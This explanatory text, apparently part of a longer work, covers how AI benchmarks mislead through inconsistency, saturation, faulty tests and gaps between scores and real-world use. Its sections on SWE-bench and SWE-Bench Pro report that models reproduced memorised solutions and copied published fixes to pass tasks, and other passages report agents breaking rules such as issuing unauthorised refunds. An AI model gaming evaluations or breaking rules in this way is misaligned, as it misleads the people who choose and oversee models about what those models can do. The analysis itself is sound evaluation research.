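An agent is predictable if its confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed. It is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks to which it gives 80 per cent confidence. It also needs to discriminate, by giving higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell which answers to check. The Brier score, based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination.

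Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised refunds, and how much harm could result:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for the worst.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but leave safety out. An agent that deleted a company's database in one job out of 100 would have a safety score of 0.99. If its other scores were around 0.8, including safety would raise its overall score. They recommend a separate, hard constraint against any fall in safety.

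The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions, and the team also repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, altered formats and tool failures. After finishing a task, the model rated its confidence.

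Accuracy rose steadily over about two years of releases, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with tool failures and changed formats, but some did much worse on reworded instructions. Newer models were better calibrated. They also generally got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds.

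Part of the lag comes from how the researchers define consistency. An agent that succeeds 10 per cent of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.64, apart from chance variation. If it improves to 50 per cent on every task, its consistency falls to 0, even though it is much more useful. Rabanser and colleagues note a similar effect on GAIA's hardest tasks, where some models are probably more consistent because they keep failing. The definition doesn't explain the sensitivity to wording or the poor discrimination.

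The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and a single setup for the agents on each. A language model judged the safety violations, and the framework excludes deliberate attacks like those that defeated KataGo.

The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have released stronger ones since. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy therefore applies to models up to mid-2026, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

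Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but say models were still far from perfect accuracy. If an agent's average accuracy over repeated runs is $a$, its outcome consistency is at least $1 - 4a(1-a)$, which is 0.996 when $a$ is 99.9 per cent. An agent that accurate would almost always get the same result when it repeated a task from the test, but it could still fail when a customer asked for the same thing in different words.

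## What saturation does to measured progress

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so close to its ceiling that the scores no longer show which is better. This can make a task look solved when systems still fail at parts of it that the test doesn't check. It can also hide improvement, because a system that gets 99 per cent of the items right has only one percentage point left to gain.

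### Points, errors and log-odds

Raising accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent cuts errors tenfold, and so does raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent. But the first step adds 9 percentage points to the score, while the second adds only 0.9.

Which measure matters depends on the use. If an office pays a clerk to correct every error in 10,000 forms, the first improvement saves 900 corrections and the second saves 90, so percentage points are a fair measure of what the office gains. If a system must complete hundreds of steps without a mistake, the proportional drop in the error rate matters more.

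To make equal proportional improvements look equal, researchers can convert accuracy $a$ to log-odds. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

| Accuracy | Errors in 10,000 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 6.91 |
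| 99.99% | 1 | 9.21 |

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent is as large a step on this scale as going from 50 to 91 per cent.

The log-odds scale magnifies noise as well as progress. Near the ceiling, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of errors, or about 0.3 for a system with ten errors and about 1 for a system with one, however many items the test has. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so a lucky guess on the only item a system would otherwise miss can produce an infinite improvement. When accuracy is near 100 per cent, log-odds are therefore useful only for large tests with very clean answer keys.

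### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 language model benchmarks for saturation. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level observed. If the top models are indistinguishable but the ceiling may be far away, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

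Their saturation index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. It divides the gap by an estimate of its standard error, then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items. If $\alpha$ is 1, every item counts fully. Akhtar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 by default, which treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. They chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise dominate the comparison.

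The choice matters when scores are close to 100 per cent. Suppose the best model scores 99.9 per cent on 10,000 items and the fifth scores 99.7, so they make 10 and 30 errors. Chance would seldom produce a difference that large. At the default setting, however, the standard error is 0.0063, the gap of 0.002 is about a third of that, and the index is 0.90, which counts as very high saturation. If every item counts fully, the standard error is 0.00063, the gap is more than three times as large as that, and the index is 0.00004. The default index is a reasonable way to compare benchmarks of very different sizes, but it isn't suited to deciding whether two particular models differ.

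At the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of these were at 0.9 or above. When $\alpha$ was changed to 1, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, although their order changed little. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated. The formula also doesn't account for how close scores are to the maximum, so a benchmark on which five models all scored about 40 per cent would get a high index even though the models had not solved it.

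Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with a high index was 42.9 per cent among those released in the past two years and 54.5 per cent among those more than five years old, but this raw trend was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed many properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. Part of the effect of size is built into the formula, because a larger $n$ lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. A larger test can still separate models that a smaller one can't.

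Hiding the test items made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if exactly two of those four had been saturated, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7 to 93 per cent. There is also no strong reason to expect secrecy to prevent saturation. A private test protects against memorised answers, but a model that has learned to do the task will still score near the maximum.

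### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how misleading a plateau can be. In each of its 500 tasks, a model receives a real problem report from an open-source Python project and must change the code to pass hidden tests, mostly written by the project's own programmers. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and removed those that seemed unfair.

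OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. Either the models were struggling with the hardest tasks or something was wrong with those tasks. To find out, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

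They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138. The most common was a test that required a detail the description left out. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function any other name would fail. In another, the tests checked fixes for three problems that the original programmers had solved together, although the description covered only one of them.

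These faults affected 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those tasks by following the description, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent. The leading model was already within three points of that.

Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that the project had added such a parameter at about that time. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description, and Gemini did this for one task given only its ID number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points this exposure added to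 their scores.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although Epoch had earlier put the error rate at only 5 to 10 per cent.

OpenAI's engineers, like the panel that reviewed ViT-3B's mistakes on ImageNet, concentrated on failures. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked solutions that had passed. Their program reads a task, looks for a requirement that a passing solution may have broken, and writes a new test for it. It keeps the test only if the human programmers' solution passes, and a second language model checks that the task asks for the behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, 7.6 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing solutions failed such a test, which lowered its score from 80.5 to 74.4 per cent. Language models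 made all these judgements, and some requirements are debatable because the task only implies them. Still, the benchmark apparently rejected some correct solutions and accepted some incomplete ones.

### What happened to its replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences should discourage AI companies from training on the code, according to Scale Labs, the research arm of the company that built the benchmark. But the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

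The headline of 算法爱好者's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) accuses OpenAI of a double standard for rejecting the benchmark just after a rival model, Grok 4.5, overtook its own. Whether or not the timing was a coincidence, the benchmark had real faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped it after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

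Scale AI found even more to change in its own benchmark, which it had reason to defend. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89. Many of the repairs affected only the grading software, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of the tasks had wrong answers. For each corrected instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the new version from the text alone.

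The repairs showed how much of the apparent difficulty had come from the test. The team examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every earlier system had failed the same 18 of them, and every leading system now solves 15 of those 18. The repairs also removed undeserved credit. With internet access, one leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks it passed. When the team blocked access to the code-sharing site GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

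The corrected benchmark was nearly saturated when it came out in October 2026.

| System | All 642 tasks (%) | Tasks failed | 51 hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1 | 6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 20 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 33 | 58.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2 | 82 | 52.9 |

The difference between four and six failures could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash looks modest on the full set, but Astra solved 46 of the 51 hard tasks and Gemini only 30. On the other 591 they were about level, so the easy tasks had diluted a large difference. (The team chose the hard tasks partly because several models had failed them, which tends to exaggerate such gaps.)

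A score of 99.4 per cent doesn't mean that Claude Opus 5 met nearly every requirement. Yao and colleagues found that 29.2 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing solutions on the original SWE-Bench Pro broke a requirement of the task. The new version drops 33 tasks because their tests were too weak, but Scale's engineers did not write new tests to replace them. Blocking the internet connection doesn't stop a model from reproducing solutions it memorised in training.

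### FrontierMath fills up in 14 months

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 with about 300 unpublished mathematics problems. The leading models solved less than 2 per cent of them. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, which has 50 research-level problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these, typically by spending weeks on a small piece of research and turning the result into a question whose answer a program can check. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), Epoch had suggested that AI might not solve some of the Tier 4 problems for decades.

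| Model | Tier 4 score (%) | Log-odds | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5 | −2.9 | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13 | −1.9 | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38 | −0.5 | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 1.6 | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2 | 2.2 | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6 | 3.7 | Corrected |

Better models explain only part of the jump from 38 to 83 per cent, because Epoch AI changed the test in between. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. A month later, it reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it had addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. If all 19 had been impossible to answer as first written, a perfect mathematician could have scored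 no more than 62 per cent on the original Tier 4.

Tier 4 is also small. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the best model led the second by one problem, which Epoch rightly described as not statistically significant. The corrected set has 43 problems, and Epoch has normally left two public examples out of the scoring. The last step in the table, from 90.2 to 97.6 per cent, therefore probably represents three problems, from 37 to 40 right answers out of 41. On the log-odds scale, this step is slightly larger than the one from 13 to 38 per cent, which represented 12 problems.

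Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared the 28 Tier 4 problems available to OpenAI with the 20 that Epoch had withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the available problems and 55 per cent of the withheld ones. If access had helped, the model should have done better on the available problems, though with so few problems the difference could be due to chance.

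Epoch has since published a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. In its first evaluation, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. A test this hard can't separate the four models that scored zero, which is the opposite problem to saturation.

### When the score becomes the goal

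Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A benchmark score depends partly on ability and partly on habits and knowledge that help only with that test. Developers who compete for the score will work on whichever raises it with less effort, and near the ceiling that is increasingly the test-specific habits and knowledge. On SWE-bench Verified, a model could score much above 83.6 per cent only by knowing what the faulty tests required.

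Developers can also gain from choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. It found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and reveal only the best. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest scorer would be expected to land about two standard errors above their true level, roughly an ordinary margin of error. Scoring the chosen version again on fresh votes would remove this advantage.

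This effort goes into scores because people use them to make decisions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team after seeing a score of 70 per cent in a sales presentation, without knowing that the benchmark's makers have disowned it. He also notes that OpenAI published a SWE-Bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 launch despite adding an asterisk to warn of possible memorisation.

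OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, with a score of 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, confirmed that score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but also published a lower one. The model scored 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. Both results are genuine, and the higher one cost less to produce, but a customer whose software discards the model's reasoning could get a result much closer to the lower one.

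Competition for scores has also produced real progress. The network designs that won on ImageNet also won on ImageNot, which would be very unlikely if researchers had only learned to exploit ImageNet. Mathematics provides similar evidence. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research problems, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a more expensive system built around it solved nine.

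So the rise on FrontierMath reflected an ability that carries over to other research problems. The experts also saw weaknesses that a test of final answers can't detect. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and the writing was generally poor.

### Keeping a benchmark useful

Replacing a benchmark's items regularly makes it harder to memorise them or tune a model to them. First Proof uses new problems in each batch, but ten problems are too few to rank strong systems, and a higher score may only mean that the new batch was easier. Its organisers can't keep batches equally difficult the way a large exam board might, because each problem has to come from new research and needs expert graders.

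Another approach is to collect items that the current best model gets wrong, train a better model on them, and repeat. These dynamic benchmarks are supposed to get harder as models improve. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, its researchers have proved that progress can stall after only a few rounds. One informal explanation is that each round concentrates on the latest model's mistakes, so the next model may fix them while getting worse elsewhere. The repaired Go programs had a similar problem, as each defence left room for a slightly different attack. The proof doesn't show that progress always stalls, but the possibility is a reason to keep testing new models on the earlier items too.

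Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. They might, for example, stop using a benchmark to rank leading models once the top five are statistically tied on two successive checks. A rule set in advance would also address much of the suspicion about OpenAI's timing, because nobody could easily discard a test just after losing the lead. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should be published with an audit trail that records what reviewers removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, and how much uncertainty remains. He points out that OpenAI published its conclusions about both coding benchmarks but not its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders couldn't check them.

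A retired benchmark may still be useful. Dan and colleagues suggest comparing systems by cost once most of them can solve the tasks. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) per solved task with one set of tools and 2.6 million with another, while its accuracy hardly changed. Developers can also rerun an easy test after an update to check that nothing has broken.

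To follow progress for longer than any single benchmark lasts, researchers can place many benchmarks on one scale. A simple version gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and assumes that

$$\ln\frac{a_{mb}}{1-a_{mb}} = k_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

where $a_{mb}$ is the model's accuracy on the benchmark and $k_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 4, and $k_b$ is 1 for both. Two models that score 99 and 99.9 per cent on the easy benchmark should then score about 64 and 95 per cent on the hard one. The fit also links models that never took the same test, provided that other models took both tests.

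Epoch's Capabilities Index is a joint scale of this general kind. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 on an index made only from mathematics benchmarks, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on one for software engineering. A single ability number can't show both results, so the index for the relevant field is more useful to a buyer. A joint scale can also inherit the faults of its benchmarks. If the answer key is wrong for a fifth of a test's items, the equation will treat the marks lost on those items as difficulty, and a model that has memorised the wrong answers will look more able.

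### When saturation means a task is solved

As Akhtar and colleagues point out, if a benchmark measures a clearly defined ability well, scores near its ceiling may mean that models have mastered that ability. To conclude this, researchers have to check a sample of the passes as well as the failures, confirm that the same systems do as well on fresh items, and look at what kinds of errors remain. They also have to limit the claim to the ability the items test. For MNIST, it is fair to say that reading single, centred digits is solved.

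When Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, it meant that some model had solved each problem at least once, in attempts by many models over many months. 量子位 notes that GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem even though its own score was below 100 per cent. Counting a problem as solved after one success, as pass@k does, is fair in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough, but it is a poor guide to how often a single attempt will succeed.

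## From test results to results in use

An office that buys a digit reader wants its accounts to be right, and reading the digits is only part of that. Even if a test's items are a fair sample of the cases a system will meet, the test usually scores one step in a longer process. For a medical system, the process might be:

$$P(\text{right care}) = P(\text{usable input}) \times P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{usable input}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{right answer})$$

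A fixed test estimates the middle term. If the other two terms are each 80 per cent, a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time leads to the right care for about 64 per cent of patients. Making the system perfect would raise that figure by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to Fudzilla, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60 per cent of those people each year. Google had built a deep learning system to detect this damage in photographs of the back of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the system on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme. It found 97 per cent of the cases that needed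 referral, while human graders found 74 per cent. Of the cases that didn't need referral, the system correctly cleared 96 per cent and the graders 98 per cent.

All of those photographs were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses in eleven Thai clinics used the system on whatever photographs they could take. The researchers watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses.

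Before the system arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Beede and colleagues found that the nurses' ability to assess photographs varied, so an expert reading within minutes would clearly help. But in the first six months the system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had taken them in rooms they couldn't darken. The system's rule was to refer those patients to a specialist, so somebody with healthy eyes might have to travel to a hospital because of a blurred picture. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for that reason. The clinics also had to upload every photograph, and when the internet failed for two hours at one of them, the nurses screened 100 patients instead of 200.

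If 79 per cent of photographs are readable, and diseased eyes produce unreadable ones as often as healthy eyes do, a system that detects 97 per cent of cases in readable photographs will itself detect only 0.79 × 0.97, or about 77 per cent, of all cases. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020, and found that the system was 94.7 per cent accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. The difficulties Beede and colleagues saw came mostly from the rooms, the internet connections and the referral rule, rather than from the system's readings.

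### The option not to answer

The system made no errors on the rejected photographs, because it gave no answer for them. Giving no answer can be right when a picture is blurred, but it earns no credit on many benchmarks.

Suppose two offices use the same model to read 10,000 forms, and the model misreads 100 of them. The first office accepts every reading. The second sends the 500 readings with the lowest confidence to a clerk, and these include 80 of the 100 mistakes. Of the 9,500 readings the second office accepts from the model, only 20 are wrong, an accuracy of 99.8 per cent. A benchmark that counts a missing answer as wrong would score the first office's system at 99 per cent and the second's at 94.8.

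Whether to defer depends on the costs. If an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, a mistake costs $c$ and a review costs $r$, deferring is cheaper on average when

$$pc > r$$

assuming that the reviewer gets it right. A clerk's glance at a form costs very little, whereas in the Thai clinics the review could cost a patient a day's travel. The same confidence threshold could therefore be sensible in the office and much too cautious in the clinic.

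In 2020 the linguist Christopher Potts told Stanford HAI that the systems of the time would answer even with very low confidence. He called a confidence threshold the easy solution, but he wanted a system that recognised which information it lacked and asked for it.

### When members of the public ask the questions

Benchmarks of medical knowledge give a model a complete description of the case, but a person at home has to decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial with 1,298 participants to measure how much this difference matters.

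Each participant read short medical scenarios from a set of ten. They had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever source they liked.

When the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The participants did no better than the control group on either measure.

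The conversations suggest that information was lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message left out relevant information. Across the trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they had the full text. Participants then often failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Small differences in wording also affected the models' replies. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

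The participants were acting out a written scenario. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or less. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher score on medical exam questions would not show this. Bean and colleagues found that neither such questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with people.

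### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers, who will have to look after the code, decide whether to merge it. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified replaces that decision with automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how often the test results match maintainers' decisions.

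METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those human patches, so their decisions are partly a matter of taste. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50 per cent. The models' scores were on average 35 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

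Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, or passed the tests without fixing the problem.

The 68 per cent figure is uncertain. With 47 patches, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 53 to 81 per cent, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 42 and 64. A maintainer may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would raise the human rate and make the models look worse by comparison.

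METR mostly assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. When it checked this on 27 tasks, it found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That rate is lower than the 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks in which OpenAI found serious faults, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainers and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. Models have improved a lot since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed. A team that wants to know how much work a coding model will save still has to count the time its own reviewers spend on the model's patches.

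### A test in which the system must ask

A benchmark can include more of the process. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model act as a panel of doctors who debate what to do next. The system had to diagnose simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results.

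| Cases | MAI-DxO (%) | Physicians (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83 | 36 |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80 | 47 |

The physicians who scored 36 per cent could use textbooks and online references. Without them, physicians scored 22 per cent. The system's advantage on the complex cases is therefore either 2.3-fold or nearly fourfold, depending on whether the physicians could use references.

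*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study and how the simulation works. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only if the doctor or system asks for it. It refuses vague requests, such as "blood work" without a named test. If someone orders a test that the original patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would reveal that the test played no part in the original diagnosis. A panel of physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies. They flagged eight as possible problems but decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

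A second language model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The simulation also adds up the price of the tests, plus $300 for each physician visit.

This kind of test includes choosing what to ask, the cost of finding out and deciding when to stop, all of which a fixed question set leaves out. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's model o3 diagnosed 78.6 per cent of cases correctly on its own, and MAI-DxO built on o3 reached 79.9 per cent. Their accuracy was nearly the same, but the average cost per case was $7,850 for o3 and $2,397 for MAI-DxO. Dominic King of Microsoft AI argued for this kind of test in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), saying that models now get full marks on multiple-choice questions but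 that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

The Gatekeeper isn't much like a patient either, because it answers in clinical language and never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question. Given what Bean and colleagues found about simulated patients, we can't assume that 83 per cent would carry over to conversations with the public. The cases from the journal all have a diagnosis to find, so they can't show how often the system would send a healthy person for a biopsy. EconoTimes also points out that the physicians worked alone, without specialist colleagues, and that the study did not measure treatment or patients' health. Microsoft plans to address some of these gaps at a hospital in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who see the same patients independently.

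Another 2026 study in *Science* tested an OpenAI model on real emergency department cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of them, against 55 per cent for physicians. The model worked from information that other people had already collected. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies the model as o1 and recommends using such systems for second opinions until prospective studies, which follow new patients, have tested them. Together, these results are good evidence that AI can outperform individual physicians at diagnosis, but much weaker evidence about whether patients will be better off.

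### The same tool in different classrooms

A randomised trial run where an AI system is used can measure its benefit directly, but the result may not apply elsewhere. If two schools each gave the same AI tutor to a randomly chosen half of their students, they might measure different benefits.

In the first school, teachers lead the sessions, and the tutor raises mathematics scores by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. In the second, students use the tutor on their own for homework, and their scores fall by 0.35 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

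This could happen if a teacher who leads the session makes sure students do the thinking, while an unsupervised student just asks for the answer. If the schools also differed in their students' ages or in the exam they set, the two trials couldn't show which difference mattered. Whatever the reason, a benchmark of how well the tutor solves or explains mathematics problems would give it a single score, which couldn't show that one school would gain and the other would lose.

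### When practitioners find a benchmark sufficient

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks in their work. Eight were in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy. Koyejo cites these interviews as evidence of the split between academic researchers and people in product and policy.

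All three groups used benchmarks to compare models. In research, a better score could be enough by itself, and one participant said a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy treated a low score as a reason to stop and a high one as a reason to keep looking. One participant called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on a benchmark.

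Participants were most satisfied when the metric closely matched the job the model had to do. Those who worked on speech recognition trusted the word error rate because users want the words to be right. A participant who worked on medical models found that multiple-choice scores did not reflect what happened in the clinic. Many participants built their own tests, and all three groups also wanted people to try the models. Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which met the expectations raised by their measured accuracy.

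The interviews can't show how common these views are, because there were 19 participants and the researchers found some of them through their own contacts. The interviews took place in September 2024, and companies may now rely on benchmarks more than these participants did. Using scores to reject models is still sound, because a model that can't answer tidy questions will rarely do better with messier ones.

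### The order of evidence for one decision

Suppose a group of clinics is considering an eye-screening system that its maker says is 99.9 per cent accurate. The clinics screen 20,000 people with diabetes a year, of whom 8 per cent, or 1,600, have eye disease that needs treatment. They can collect evidence in four steps, starting with the cheapest and safest. Before they begin, they should write down what result at each step would make them stop.

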